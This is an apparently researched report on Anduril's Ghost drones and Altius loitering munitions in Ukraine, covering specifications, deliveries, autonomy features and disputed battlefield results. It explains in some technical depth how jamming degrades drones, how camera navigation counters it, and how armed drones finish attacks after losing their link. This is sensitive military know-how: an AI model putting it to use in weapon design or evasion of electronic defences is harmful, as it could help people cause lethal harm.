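# Anduril's Ghost drones and Altius loitering munitions in Ukraine

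## What are the Ghost and the Altius, and how did they reach Ukraine?

The Ghost and the Altius are small drones that the American company Anduril has sent to Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The Ghost is an electric helicopter that carries a camera for surveillance. The Altius is a winged drone launched from a tube. Its armed versions are loitering munitions, which can circle over an area before they dive into a target and explode.

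Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook, started Anduril in California in 2017 with four co-founders, including its chief executive, Brian Schimpf. Garfinkle reported in *Inside Anduril* (2026) that by May 2026 the company had more than 8,000 employees, revenue of $2.2 billion for the previous year and a US Army deal worth up to $20 billion over ten years.

### The Ghost

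A Ghost is laid out like a helicopter, with one main rotor and a small tail rotor, but its body is little more than a rail with equipment clipped to it. Airforce Technology lists the Ghost 4, which Anduril launched in September 2020, as 2.72 metres long and 42 centimetres wide, with a rotor 2.27 metres across. American and British forces had already been flying earlier versions.

Most small drones have four or more propellers, but the Ghost 4 has a single rotor. Luckey explained the choice in *China made the best drones. Now Anduril does*, the post that announced the drone. A single rotor is harder to build and program, but one large rotor spreads the aircraft's weight over a wider disk of air, so hovering takes less power and makes less noise. Luckey promised more than 100 minutes of flight with a real load, and a maximum payload of "dozens of pounds".

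Anduril now publishes much lower figures for the basic Ghost: a flight time of 55 minutes, a payload of 4.5 kg and a weight of 17 kg. The two sets of figures may be based on different batteries or loads. The lower set is probably the safer guide to what a Ukrainian unit had in 2022. Anduril also gives a range of 12 km, which is presumably the limit of the operator's radio link, since a helicopter with 55 minutes of battery could fly much farther.

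The Ghost is a reconnaissance drone. It normally carries a stabilised camera that works in visible light and infrared, and its payload rail can also hold radio relays, loudspeakers or lasers that mark targets for weapons fired by others. It folds into a slim rifle case, and Anduril says one person can have it ready to fly in under two minutes without tools.

Anduril showed a redesign, the Ghost-X, in London on 12 September 2023. According to C4ISRNET, a stronger propulsion system lets it carry two batteries, which brings the flight time to 75 minutes and doubles the payload to 9 kg. Anduril puts its range at 25 km and its weight at 25 kg. An Anduril official told Janes that the Ghost-X was meant to fill the gap between quadcopters, which cannot stay up for long, and winged reconnaissance drones. (For 2024 Army Recognition lists 90 minutes and about 11 kg, so the specification has kept moving.)

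The Ghost-X also has an optional module that navigates by camera when satellite navigation fails. It is a response to electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to block or deceive an enemy's communications, navigation and sensors. The crudest kind is jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out either the satellite signal that the drone uses to find its position or the link to its operator. By 2024, Russian jamming of operator links had made many of Ukraine's cheap civilian drones useless, as NPR's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager. Now he makes AI weapons* (2024) described.

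### The Altius

Anduril acquired the Altius by buying its designer, Area-I, a company Nick Alley founded in Georgia in 2009. The Altius (Agile-Launched, Tactically-Integrated Unmanned System) had no civilian market. It was aimed mainly at the US Army, which wanted small, expendable drones that helicopter crews could launch ahead of them to scout or disrupt radar in places too dangerous for the helicopter.

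Anduril announced the purchase on 1 April 2021. Neither company would tell FedScoop the price. Schimpf told Defense News that Anduril had the software but lacked a cheap airframe to put it on, and that one operator could control dozens of Altius drones launched from a single aircraft. Anduril planned to coordinate the drones with Lattice, its program for planning missions and directing several machines at once. Schimpf still describes the Altius as designed for launch from aircraft, though it also flies from vehicles, ships and ground launchers.

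The Altius-600 is the smaller of the two current sizes. It leaves its launch tube folded, then its wings, tail and propeller spring out. *Anduril ALTIUS* (Parsch, 2024) lists a length of one metre, a wingspan of 2.54 metres, a weight of 12.2 kg and a nose payload of up to 3.2 kg. The payload can be a camera, a radio relay, jamming equipment or a warhead. An unarmed Altius-600 can land on its belly and fly again.

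Nearly every press report on the drone gives it a range of 440 km and an endurance of four hours. These figures are inconsistent with the speeds in Parsch's list, a cruise of 60 km/h and a maximum of 90 km/h. The drone would cover only 240 km in four hours at cruising speed, and it would need almost five hours to cover 440 km at maximum speed. Parsch warns that the sources vary and that the figures may be inaccurate. It seems safest to treat 440 km as a manufacturer's best case.

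Area-I and Anduril unveiled the larger Altius-700 in November 2021. Anduril announced armed versions, the Altius-600M and 700M, on 6 October 2022. Chris Brose, then Anduril's chief strategy officer, told Breaking Defense that they were the first weapon the company had talked about developing (*Meet Anduril’s new loitering munitions*, 2022).

The two differ a lot in what they can destroy. The 600M weighs between 9 and 12 kg, and its nose can carry roughly 3 kg, including the warhead. The 700M weighs up to about 29 kg, of which around 15 kg can be warhead. Anduril compares it to the Hellfire missile and markets it for use against tanks. Luckey's statement to NPR that an Altius could carry a 30-pound warhead was true only of the 700M.

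Anduril advertises the 700M's targeting as "man-in-the-loop", a term for systems in which a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human "on the loop", the machine can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

### How far does the armed Altius-700M fly?

Published answers run from 160 to 500 km, a spread wide enough to change what the weapon is for.

The highest range given for the 700M, 310 miles (500 km), looks like a mix-up. It comes from The War Zone's *Our First Look At An ALTIUS-600M Loitering Munition Detonating* (2023), but Anduril's website had listed 310 miles for the *unarmed* 700. Brose had also told Breaking Defense that the loitering munition version of the 700 would fly "less far" than that of the 600, which rules out 500 km if the 600 manages 440 km at best. The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A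 Target* (2024) gives the 310 miles as the range of the unarmed aircraft and cites Anduril's figures for the 700M as 100 miles (160 km) and 75 minutes.

The middle figure is newer and comes from a customer. Lieutenant Colonel Jim Lawson, who manages the weapon for the US Army, put the armed version's range at about 290 km in May 2026 (Roaten, *US Army to fire armed LRPF from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*, 2026). He was speaking at an exercise in Morocco, whose director said one of the munitions had flown a 250 km loitering pattern. To do that in 75 minutes, it would have had to average 200 km/h, so the army's 2026 model probably stays up longer than the one Anduril described in 2024. Britain ordered Altius-700Ms for Ukraine in March 2025, between those two dates, so either figure could apply to them.

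The 600M's reported range is also somewhat doubtful, because the 440 km that Janes gives is exactly the figure for the unarmed 600. Anduril disclosed no range for either armed version at the launch, as Reim noted in *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. But company literature lists more than four hours of endurance for the 600M, according to Jennings in *Ukraine conflict*, so 440 km may be about right.

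### The delivery record

The evidence for what reached Ukraine comes from American and British government announcements, Anduril's own statements, and unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The US Department of Defense published *Biden Administration Announces Additional Security Assistance for Ukraine* on the first anniversary of the invasion, and the UK government issued a press release on 6 March 2025. Almost all of the unnamed accounts come from Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, a November 2025 investigation that drew on more than a dozen interviews.

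| Date | Aircraft | Source | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the war | About 40 Ghosts | Reuters | One unnamed person with direct knowledge |
| 24 February 2023 | Altius-600, number unknown, in a $2 billion US package | Department of Defense | Official, but a plan to buy and not a delivery |
| 2023 | About 100 Altius, version unknown | Reuters | Two unnamed sources |
| December 2023 | Ghost-X, number unknown | Anduril, to Reuters | The company's word |
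| 6 March 2025 | Altius-600M and 700M, number unknown, for nearly £30 million | UK government | Official; the defence ministry later confirmed delivery |

It is unclear who paid for the 40 Ghosts. Luckey told NPR that Anduril had hardware in Ukraine from the second week of the war. According to dev.ua's *Our autonomous weapons have destroyed the Russian military machine*, he wrote in 2025 that the company had supplied some technology and work there at its own expense. He didn't name specific systems in either statement, so the Ghosts may have been a gift, and they may have arrived after the second week.

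The United States arms Ukraine by two routes, one much faster than the other. Under presidential drawdown, the Pentagon ships equipment from its own stores and orders replacements for itself later. Under the Ukraine Security Assistance Initiative, it orders new equipment from manufacturers, who may first have to build it. The Altius-600, announced in February 2023, came by the second, slower route. The Pentagon said at the time that the announcement only began the contracting, and DefenseScoop wrote in *US commits to procuring a variety of additional drones for Ukraine* that delivery could take many months.

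The lag between promise and contract was real. By 31 January 2023 the Pentagon had told Congress of $7.1 billion in such purchases and had signed contracts for $2.9 billion, according to the Department of Defense's *Ukraine Contracting Actions* (2023). That list names no Altius, which is no surprise a few weeks before the announcement. (It does name a Phoenix Ghost. That is a different drone from a different company, AEVEX.)

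The Altius's appeal for Ukraine was its range. Gould noted that Washington had refused to send larger long-range drones such as the Reaper, partly for fear that Russia would recover one from a crash. The War Zone's *Ukraine Gets Huge Boost In Deadly Drone Capabilities From U.S* said the Altius-600's advertised range could make it one of Ukraine's longest-range strike weapons, but noted that nobody had said whether these drones would carry warheads or the default camera turret.

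The roughly 100 Altius that Reuters' sources counted in 2023 may be the ones in this American purchase. The dates allow it, but Reuters does not say who paid for them or which version was sent. They were probably 600s, since Anduril did not test the 700M with a live warhead until September of that year.

A profile of Luckey that OODA Loop excerpted says the US government bought "hundreds" of Altius-600Ms for Ukraine. That figure and Reuters' count could both be right if the first 100 were one instalment of a larger order. Anduril says it has shipped hundreds of systems to Ukraine, but doesn't break them down by type or year. Reuters' count is more useful for the 2023 delivery because it has a date and at least a description of its source.

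The account of the Ghost-X's arrival comes from Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior, who told Reuters that the new model went to the front in December 2023 and showed that Anduril had addressed the lessons from earlier that year. When Anduril launched the model in London three months before, the customers it credited by name for their advice were British and American. This does not contradict Prior, but it is unclear how much of the redesign was based on experience in Ukraine.

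The British contract is the best documented of the five. The money came from the International Fund for Ukraine, a pool of more than £1.3 billion in pledges that Britain administers and ten other countries have contributed to. The deal covers launchers and spare parts as well as drones, so the number of aircraft is hard to estimate from the price. The British government said the deal was meant to counter Russian aggression in the Black Sea, and in November 2025 its defence ministry told Reuters that the Altius drones had recently gone to the Ukrainian Navy.

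Some trade reports confuse this contract with the earlier delivery. The Polish magazine Altair, for example, reports that the roughly 100 Altius delivered in 2023 came under an internationally financed contract. The confusion probably began because Reuters mentions the two in consecutive sentences, but they are two years apart and only the later one has a known link to the fund. The distinction matters when judging the aircraft, because Ukrainian complaints made in 2023 or 2024 about the Altius cannot concern the drones that Britain ordered in 2025.

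## What can these drones do without a pilot?

According to Anduril, a Ghost or an Altius can carry out most of a mission by itself once an operator has set the task, but a person gives the armed Altius the order to attack. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others, and it is weakest for Ukraine. In a statement quoted in Calibre Defence's *UK buys Altius-M loitering munitions for Ukraine*, Luckey claimed in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed Russian equipment protected by electronic warfare, but he did not specify which automatic functions the crews had used.

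More is known about other drones in the war, mainly from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS held dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The study covers the war up to about the end of 2024 and includes no case study of an Anduril drone.

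In the table, "demonstrated" means Anduril or the US Army has shown the function in a test or exercise. "Advertised" means the only evidence is the company's description. The last column follows CSIS.

| Step | Ghost | Altius | Other drones in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly a planned route | Advertised | Demonstrated | In use |
| Navigate without satellites | Advertised, as an option on the Ghost-X | Reported in the trade press, no public demonstration | In use |
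| Find and classify objects | Advertised | Demonstrated | In use |
| Share data and tasks between drones | Advertised | Demonstrated | Small experiments |
| Choose what to attack | Unarmed | A soldier chose in a 2023 exercise | The operator chooses |
| Fly the final attack | Unarmed | Demonstrated | In use |

### Planning and flight

A mission starts in Anduril's Lattice software. One version, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, directs teams of machines "under human supervision" and is not tied to one make of aircraft, according to Defence Leaders' *Anduril Launches Software to Manage Teams of Autonomous Systems*. The operator gives it a goal, and it breaks the goal down into tasks for each aircraft.

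Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a September 2024 demonstration in Texas, where Anduril showed journalists how one engineer could direct four small jet drones. Before take-off, planners can set the patrol area, choose formations and behaviours from a ready-made set, and decide whether the drones must ask permission before they engage. In the air, the engineer needed only a few spoken code words. The software requested permission twice, once to intercept a simulated intruder and once to fire a simulated missile at it. The magazine, whose travel costs Anduril had paid, warned that it was impossible to know how much of the demonstration was pre-programmed.

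Planners can therefore choose whether to require a person's approval, and the software could presumably run without it. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* similarly reports that in other military programs of this kind, only policy requires a human's explicit approval for lethal force.

The helicopter magazine Vertical wrote that the Ghost 4 needs no further input after the user sets its mission, and that training takes less than an hour. The article is based on an interview with Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, so it is closer to an advertisement than to a test. The evidence for the Altius is better. At a US Army exercise in 2022, one operator controlled Altius-600s launched in four waves of seven, The War Zone reported. Nobody can steer seven aircraft by hand at once, so the drones must have been flying their own routes.

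### How jamming affects a drone

A drone that flies its own route usually still depends on satellite navigation and on a link that carries the operator's commands to the drone and video back, and jammers attack both.

Without the satellite signal, the drone's computer has to estimate the position from speed, heading and the time since the last good fix. Small errors add up. As an illustration, suppose that the position error grows by 1 percent of the distance flown:

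error = 0.01 × distance

If a drone's position error is assumed to be 1 percent of the distance flown, the error is 250 m after 25 km and 1 km after 100 km. The 1 percent is not a measured figure for either drone. A 250 m error in a Ghost's position would carry over into every target position it reported to the artillery. An Altius that was 1 km off course might never get its target in view, since CSIS puts the average range of automatic target recognition in combat at about 1 km.

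When the radio link fails, the drone may still be flying, but the operator cannot see its video or correct its course. Calibre Defence notes that even partial jamming can distort the picture or degrade the commands. According to CSIS, Russia uses portable jammers to protect a radius of 200 to 300 m around valuable equipment, and larger installations with powerful generators to disrupt signals over a much wider area. Hills, buildings and Ukraine's own jammers also cut links.

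A camera can replace satellite navigation in two ways. In visual odometry, the computer measures how the ground shifts from one image to the next and works out how far the drone has travelled. This slows the drift but doesn't end it. In map matching, the computer finds the drone's position by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images, which resets the error to near zero. In the illustration above, a fix every 10 km would keep the drift to about 100 m, however far the drone flew. CSIS reports that some Ukrainian long-range drones use map matching to get past a belt of Russian jammers about 60 km wide. Visual navigation can be harder at altitude, because the ground shows fewer distinct features from higher up. For this reason, drones made by the American company Skydio could at first use it only below 30 m. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 m.

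The Ghost-X's optional camera module is one such system, though C4ISRNET did not report which method it uses or how accurate it is. Even less is public about the Altius. Calibre Defence writes, without naming a source, that the armed versions "are understood" to use artificial intelligence for part of their navigation and target detection.

Cameras can't fix a jammed radio link, but some drones can move the link to a clear frequency. CSIS reports that the Vector, a reconnaissance drone from the German company Quantum Systems, finds and switches to other frequencies automatically, while an older Skydio model with fixed frequencies kept losing contact under Russian jamming. The Ghost-X may well switch frequencies too, but this is unconfirmed. Anduril's launch statement, as C4ISRNET reported it, promised an optional long-range communications kit and "hardened navigation and communications",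 but did not mention frequency switching.

In 2024, Anduril still had more testing to do on how its drones handle lost signals, at least for its jet drones. Diem Salmon, an Anduril vice president, told journalists in Texas that "perfect GPS and perfect comms is not reality" and that the company would test for this much more as the software matured, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

### Finding and choosing a target

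The Ghost carries a computer that searches its sensor data for objects of interest. At the 2020 launch, Anduril said the computer could perform 32 trillion operations per second and could identify, classify and track objects even over a poor data link (Reagan, *Anduril Unleashes Ghost Defense Drone*, 2020). (*Vertical* gives 3.2 trillion, probably a misplaced decimal point.) Processing data on board helps against jamming, because sending a vehicle's type and position takes far less radio capacity than sending live video.

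Luckey told Vertical that a Ghost running low on battery can already hand its target over to another. The operator pushes a button, and the second drone takes off, finds the target, checks that it is the same one and continues the watch. As an example of what Ghosts could do, he imagined 12 of them spaced a kilometre apart over a battlefield like Ukraine's. If one detected a tank, it would circle the tank and send firing data to the artillery while the others closed the gap. He gave no test results for either the handover or the group of 12.

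Anduril made its broadest claim for the Altius in October 2022, when it announced the armed versions. In a statement quoted by Reim, the company said the drone "has demonstrated autonomous coordinated strike, target recognition and collaborative teaming", but gave no place, date or result. The teaming claim is easy to believe, because several Altius-600s had passed target information to other drones, such as the much larger Gray Eagle, at an army exercise in 2020, as Roque reported in *Unmanned-Unmanned teaming* (2020). It is unclear what Anduril meant by "coordinated strike". It may have meant only what the drones did in the 2022 exercise, where, according to The War Zone, they hunted and destroyed *simulated* enemy positions.

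A US Army exercise in 2023, EDGE23, shows more clearly what the software does and what a soldier does. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise* (2023) reports that Lattice first controlled an Altius-600 that acted as a decoy for enemy air defences, and a Textron drone that searched from a distance for the radars of anti-aircraft missiles. When the Textron drone detected signals, an unarmed Altius-600 and an armed 600M moved in to search more closely. Once they had positively identified a missile site, a soldier labelled it hostile and authorised the 600M to strike. The software then sent the unarmed Altius to assess the damage without a separate order.

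It is unclear who sent in the pair. Unmanned Systems Technology reports that the software did, while The War Zone reports that a single operator did, using Lattice. If the software sent them, it had already chosen where to search and which weapon to bring, and the soldier's role was to accept or reject the possible target the search found.

### Flying the attack

After the soldier approves the attack, the Altius's onboard software flies the final phase by itself, Anduril told The War Zone. But the company also advertises that the operator keeps "decisive control over tasking and terminal execution". Both can be true if the operator can correct or call off the attack while the link works. The VGI-9, a targeting system common on Ukrainian drones, works roughly like this, according to CSIS. The pilot locks it onto a target, the software flies the dive, and the pilot can make small corrections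 if the connection holds.

Anduril reported that its Altius 700M made six direct hits in six missions on a test range in Utah in September 2023, three of them with live warheads. The War Zone's account of those tests doesn't mention jamming.

Automatic tracking makes a small jammer beside the target much less useful. If the jammer reaches 300 m and the operator locks on from 1 km away, the drone can keep tracking the target after the operator loses the picture. At 90 km/h, the top speed that Parsch lists for the Altius-600, it would cover the last 300 m in 12 seconds. Nobody could stop it in that time if, for example, an ambulance pulled up, but it would only be attacking the target that the operator had already chosen.

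Software that protects a drone from jamming also takes over judgements that used to be the operator's, and it takes over far more of them when the link fails a long way from the target. No operator has seen the target at that point, so either the drone abandons the attack or its software has to pick out the object that fits the description loaded before launch. Losing satellite navigation makes this worse, because with an error of 1 km, coordinates no longer identify a single vehicle. Some Ukrainian firms are moving towards this kind of autonomy. ZIR is working on a drone that would fly without any contact and find and attack targets within a set zone, according to CSIS. In the systems already at the front, people still made the decision to attack.

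CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The estimate is for drones in Ukraine generally, and seems to describe mainly the small, cheap quadcopters that a pilot flies through a video feed. It is based on interviewees from several military organisations and companies, who agreed on the figures. CSIS gives no count of missions, and companies that make such systems have an interest in a high success rate.

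The gain is probably smaller for good pilots. According to the same study, highly skilled operators already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand, so a rate of 70 to 80 percent would roughly double theirs. CSIS also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits only the top of its starting range. A rise from 10 percent would be seven- or eightfold. Success is loosely defined, since operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it. These figures cannot be applied to the Altius, which flies much farther than a quadcopter and has more time to lose track of its position.

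### The Black Hawk test

The fullest public demonstration of the Altius came in summer 2026, when an American Black Hawk helicopter launched several Altius-700s. *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm of Altius-700* (Militarnyi, 2026) dates the pictures of the launch to August, but that seems to be only when Anduril released them. The test was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day army exercise in California that was already under way in July (Borgeson, 2026, *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*).

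Anduril wrote on 31 August that the crew had used a hunter-killer team of Altius-700s "to autonomously find the target, pass data across the formation, and strike". GeenStijl's *Anduril lanceert Altius-700 'loitering drone' met bereik van 460 kilometer* (2026) reproduces the post. The army's account, *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* (Ballew, 2026), does not name the Altius but probably describes the same flight. Two drones with infrared sensors detected, identified and located the target and reported it, and a third hit it. The third was very likely an armed 700M, since the army had named that model beforehand as the munition for the test and the footage shows a strike on what looks like an armoured vehicle (The Aviationist, *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700*, 2026).

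Helicopter crews launched and controlled the drones in this test, according to The Aviationist. The U.S. Army's *Army conducts successful Launched Effects-Medium Range flight test on Black Hawk* (2026) describes crews doing the same in a trial in Virginia in June. Reconnaissance drones sent target coordinates to the corps, a high level of command, to help it decide on further strikes. Roaten reported in May that, apart from the pilot, the army planned to use only contractors and programme staff for the live firing, rather than ordinary soldiers, because the technology was new and risky.

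It is not clear from any of these accounts who approved the strike. Anduril's statements about the Altius suggest that a person did, and at the exercise in Morocco that May, soldiers took over the 700M for the final phase of its flight. But Ballew writes that in a separate demonstration the munition "independently identified" its target and destroyed it after launch from a crewed aircraft. The software may have picked out a target nobody had pointed to, or it may have recognised, at the end of the flight, a vehicle that a person had already assigned to it, which would be a much smaller step towards autonomy.

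## How well did they work in Ukraine?

The Ghosts that Anduril sent in 2022 performed badly under Russian jamming, which the company doesn't deny. The Altius's record is more disputed. One Ukrainian service stopped using it in 2024, while Anduril claims that it has destroyed a great deal of Russian equipment, and the British government reports that Ukraine's navy is satisfied with it. Neither Anduril nor Ukraine has published a count of launches and hits, and the Ukrainian armed forces declined to discuss the drones with Reuters, citing state-secrets laws. The available evidence therefore consists of company statements, remarks by governments that bought the drones, and press accounts from anonymous sources.

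### The Ghost

Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. One person with direct knowledge said that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and jammed satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. The two problems probably made each other worse, since a drone that loses its radio link behind a hill has to navigate without its operator, which is harder when satellite navigation is jammed.

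Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming from the start of the war. That is partly fair, since jamming also grounded many of Ukraine's cheap civilian drones. But the Ghost was a military drone, and Anduril had advertised since 2020 that it could work over a poor data link, so Ukrainian soldiers could reasonably have expected it to cope with jamming better.

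Anduril conceded more in a blog post published after Reuters asked for comment. It wrote that both the Ghost and the Altius had "struggled in the highly kinetic battlefield environment" early in the war, according to a passage quoted in *Australia and Anduril* (2026) on The Bitcoin Pulse, a blog critical of the company.

Anduril says the Ghost-X, at the front since December 2023, fixed the problem. According to the blog post, as summarised in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril's engineers worked alongside Ukrainian units at the company's expense, and the redesigned drone later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in the US government's electronic warfare tests. Chomsky gives no results from either. But the jamming complaints that Reuters collected concern the first model, so they don't contradict Anduril's claim about the Ghost-X.

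Some outside praise of the Ghost-X is hard to use as evidence. *Newest Replicator drones proven on battlefields of Ukraine* (Defense One, November 2024) cites an unnamed source who said Ukrainian fighters had flown the Ghost-X since the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. Anduril first showed that model in September 2023, so the source presumably meant the older Ghost, the model that Reuters' sources criticised. The source also described drones that relay data to one another and move out of a jammer's range when it switches on. But the description began with "Let's say", and it reads more like an explanation of what such a network could do than a report of something that happened.

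The American military seems to like the Ghost-X. The Pentagon picked it that month for Replicator, an effort to field cheap autonomous systems quickly. According to Anduril figures reported by Chomsky, 13 US Army units flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year. One brigade of the 10th Mountain Division flew over 200 of those hours in nearly 400 sorties. Those flights averaged about half an hour, well short of the 75 minutes Anduril advertised at the launch, though soldiers on exercise have little reason to drain the battery. Anduril also said that the brigade "performed 300 percent more effectively against the opposing force" than units without the drone, but it is unclear what that figure measures.

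The army had at least one bad crash with a Ghost. A video from an exercise at Hohenfels in Germany in January 2025 showed the drone spinning out of control and coming down near soldiers. Anduril told Reuters that a rotor was at fault and that it had fixed the problem. Major Geoffrey Carmichael, a spokesperson for the division, said that the Ghost-X had performed strongly in cold, hot and high places, but that units wanted better "power management in extreme cold", which would matter to a Ukrainian unit in winter. The exercises are much less useful for judging how the drone handles jamming because, as The Bitcoin Pulse notes, Russian electronic warfare was more intense than anything in American testing.

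### The Altius

The most damaging report on the Altius is The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Soldiers in the combat units of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that their Altius drones crashed and missed their targets. The SBU stopped using them in 2024.

Other outlets' summaries of the Journal's report differ on how much jamming was to blame. TurDef's *Ukrainian Security Service SBU Halts Altius UAVs' Operation* attributes the decision to lost connections and missed targets "in the presence of jamming". Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front* also blames electronic warfare, but adds frequent malfunctions and unreliability. Garfinkle lists crashes, misses and trouble with electronic warfare as separate complaints. The cause matters for judging later drones, because better radios and navigation might fix a weakness to jamming but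 not mechanical faults.

Palmer Luckey, by contrast, wrote in March 2025 that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". He did not list targets, dates or units. Anduril later told Reuters, in equally general terms, that its systems had proven effective against many high-value enemy assets.

In July 2025 Anduril released a photograph of an Altius-600M launching at night on what the company called a combat mission to destroy enemy equipment, but it didn't name the country. Militarnyi's *Anduril Shows Altius 600M in Action for the First Time in Ukraine* inferred that it was Ukraine, the only country known to be using the drone in combat. The photograph is decent evidence that someone fired an Altius at Russian forces, but it doesn't show whether the drone hit anything. If the photograph was recent, some Ukrainian unit was still using the Altius after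 the SBU had stopped.

The most favourable official statement came from the British defence ministry, which told Reuters in November 2025 that the Ukrainian Navy had "expressed their satisfaction" with the drones Britain bought. This praise came second-hand from the government that chose the weapon, and the navy had good reason to be polite about a gift. The drones had only recently arrived, so its satisfaction may have been more with the delivery or training than with results in combat.

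The navy's view and the SBU's are easy to reconcile because the two used different batches of drones, at least a year apart, and the naval batch included the larger 700M. They may also have used the drones for different work. Britain bought the drones for the Black Sea, where no hills block the radio link and there is less clutter around a target.

Luckey's claim is harder to reconcile with the SBU's experience. He made it on the day Britain announced its order, before those drones could have been delivered, so the hits he claimed must have come from earlier shipments, which also supplied the SBU. Other units may have had better luck with the drones, or the SBU may have hit some valuable targets before it lost patience. A weapon that usually misses can still destroy equipment worth a lot of money if crews save it for expensive targets.

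### Could a drone that usually misses have done so much damage?

Anduril's blog post mentioned a hit rate of 10 to 15 percent, which seems to refer to drones in general rather than the Altius specifically. Chomsky reports that Russian electronic warfare left "many drones" with effective hit rates that low, while The Bitcoin Pulse says "most drones". The figure can't describe the Ghost, which is unarmed. CSIS gives a similar range for Ukrainian drones without autonomous navigation, so 10 to 15 percent is a reasonable guess for an Altius under heavy jamming, but nobody has published a measured rate for the Altius in Ukraine.

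The guess is good enough for a rough check on Luckey's claim. The average value that each hit would have to destroy is

value per hit = total damage / (munitions fired × hit rate)

The table assumes that "hundreds of millions" means $200 million, the smallest amount that fits the words. It also assumes that Ukraine fired every Altius it received, that all of them carried warheads, and that each hit destroyed one target. Reuters' sources counted about 100 Altius delivered in 2023. The 300 in the table is an assumption, chosen because Anduril says it has sent hundreds of systems. The 70 percent rows use the lower end of CSIS's estimate for drones with autonomous navigation.

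| Munitions fired | Hit rate | Hits | Value each hit must destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | $20 million |
| 100 | 15% | 15 | $13 million |
| 100 | 70% | 70 | $2.9 million |
| 300 | 10% | 30 | $6.7 million |
| 300 | 15% | 45 | $4.4 million |
| 300 | 70% | 210 | $1.0 million |

A modern tank costs a few million dollars, and an air-defence system or a large radar can cost well over ten million. If there were 100 drones and few of them hit, nearly every hit would have had to be on something like an air-defence system. That is unlikely, although Luckey did say that the targets included critical hardware protected by electronic warfare. If there were 300 drones, hits on a mixture of tanks and more expensive targets would have been enough.

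The assumptions are generous to Luckey. Some of the drones were probably unarmed, some must have been used for training or lost before launch, and the 600M's nose can carry only about 3 kg, which will often damage a vehicle without destroying it. Each of these raises the required value per hit. His claim isn't absurd, even if the SBU's complaints are entirely accurate, but it requires a few hundred drones, very valuable targets or a hit rate well above what Anduril considered normal.

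### Hits and crashes outside Ukraine

The armed Altius has hit nearly all its targets in reported range tests. It scored six hits in six missions at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah in 2023, against targets that included armour and infrastructure, according to Anduril's statement in Military Embedded Systems' *Loitering munitions hit targets in live fire testing in Utah* (2024). *Drone Test*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Spoils of War, noted that the target in Anduril's video looked like a black cross on white desert, a very easy target for a camera.

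In a larger test in June 2026, Taiwan's army fired Altius-600Ms at targets at sea for the first time. The military reported a 100 percent hit rate, according to ETtoday's *陸軍天馬操演Altius-600M無人機首度對海打擊 命中率100％* (2026). FTV News (2026) reported that the army fired more than a dozen. That fits *Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets* (Lariosa, 2026), which describes at least three launchers with four drones each.

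If the army counted honestly, 12 hits out of 12 is quite strong evidence that the drone itself is accurate. If the shots were independent, a weapon with a 15 percent hit rate would have less than one chance in a billion of doing this, and one with a 78 percent rate would have about one chance in twenty. But neither FTV News nor Lariosa mentions any jamming at the exercise, and a drone that is very accurate on a clear radio channel can still miss most of the time near a Russian jammer. The result therefore doesn't dispel rumours that Ukraine had dropped the Altius for poor accuracy, although FTV News concluded that it did.

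The Altius has also crashed in tests in the United States. In November 2025 a US Air Force plane released one over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to see whether it could take flight and conduct surveillance, and it nosedived 8,000 feet (about 2.4 km) into the ground. A second spiralled to the ground in a separate test shortly afterwards. Reuters reported both crashes, citing an Air Force test summary, and did not mention jamming in either case. Some of the crashes that SBU soldiers saw may therefore also have been ordinary failures rather than the result of jamming.

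Prior called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests, and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments. Even if every flight had lasted the advertised four hours, that would be at least 500 flights, and the true number is probably much higher. Two crashes in 500 flights would not be alarming for a cheap drone, but Reuters could not find out how many other flights had failed, and Prior did not say. The Pentagon announced a further Altius purchase of up to $50 million on the day of the Air Force demonstration.

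Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, also blamed the bad press on established defence contractors, telling Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that they were trying to knock the company down and would "fight dirty". Rivals may well have tipped off reporters. That would be a reason to check the unnamed sources more carefully, but it would not weaken the evidence from an Air Force summary or a video that Reuters verified.

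### Other drones in the same war

By May 2026 Schimpf was more candid, admitting to Garfinkle that the Altius had not matched Ukraine's needs. He explained that launching from aircraft suits American forces fighting far from their bases, while Ukraine did better with cheap, ground-launched drones that were easy to mass-produce. He said that if the war were to start a year from then, Anduril would send its Barracuda missile first.

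This statement deserves more weight than the company's others because Schimpf had a commercial reason to say the opposite, though he was also promoting the Barracuda. His explanation leaves out jamming and does not account for the Eglin drone that crashed after release from an aircraft, the use for which he said the Altius was designed. Anduril told Garfinkle that Ukraine continues to use the Altius, and Schimpf's growth plans still include selling it there in volume.

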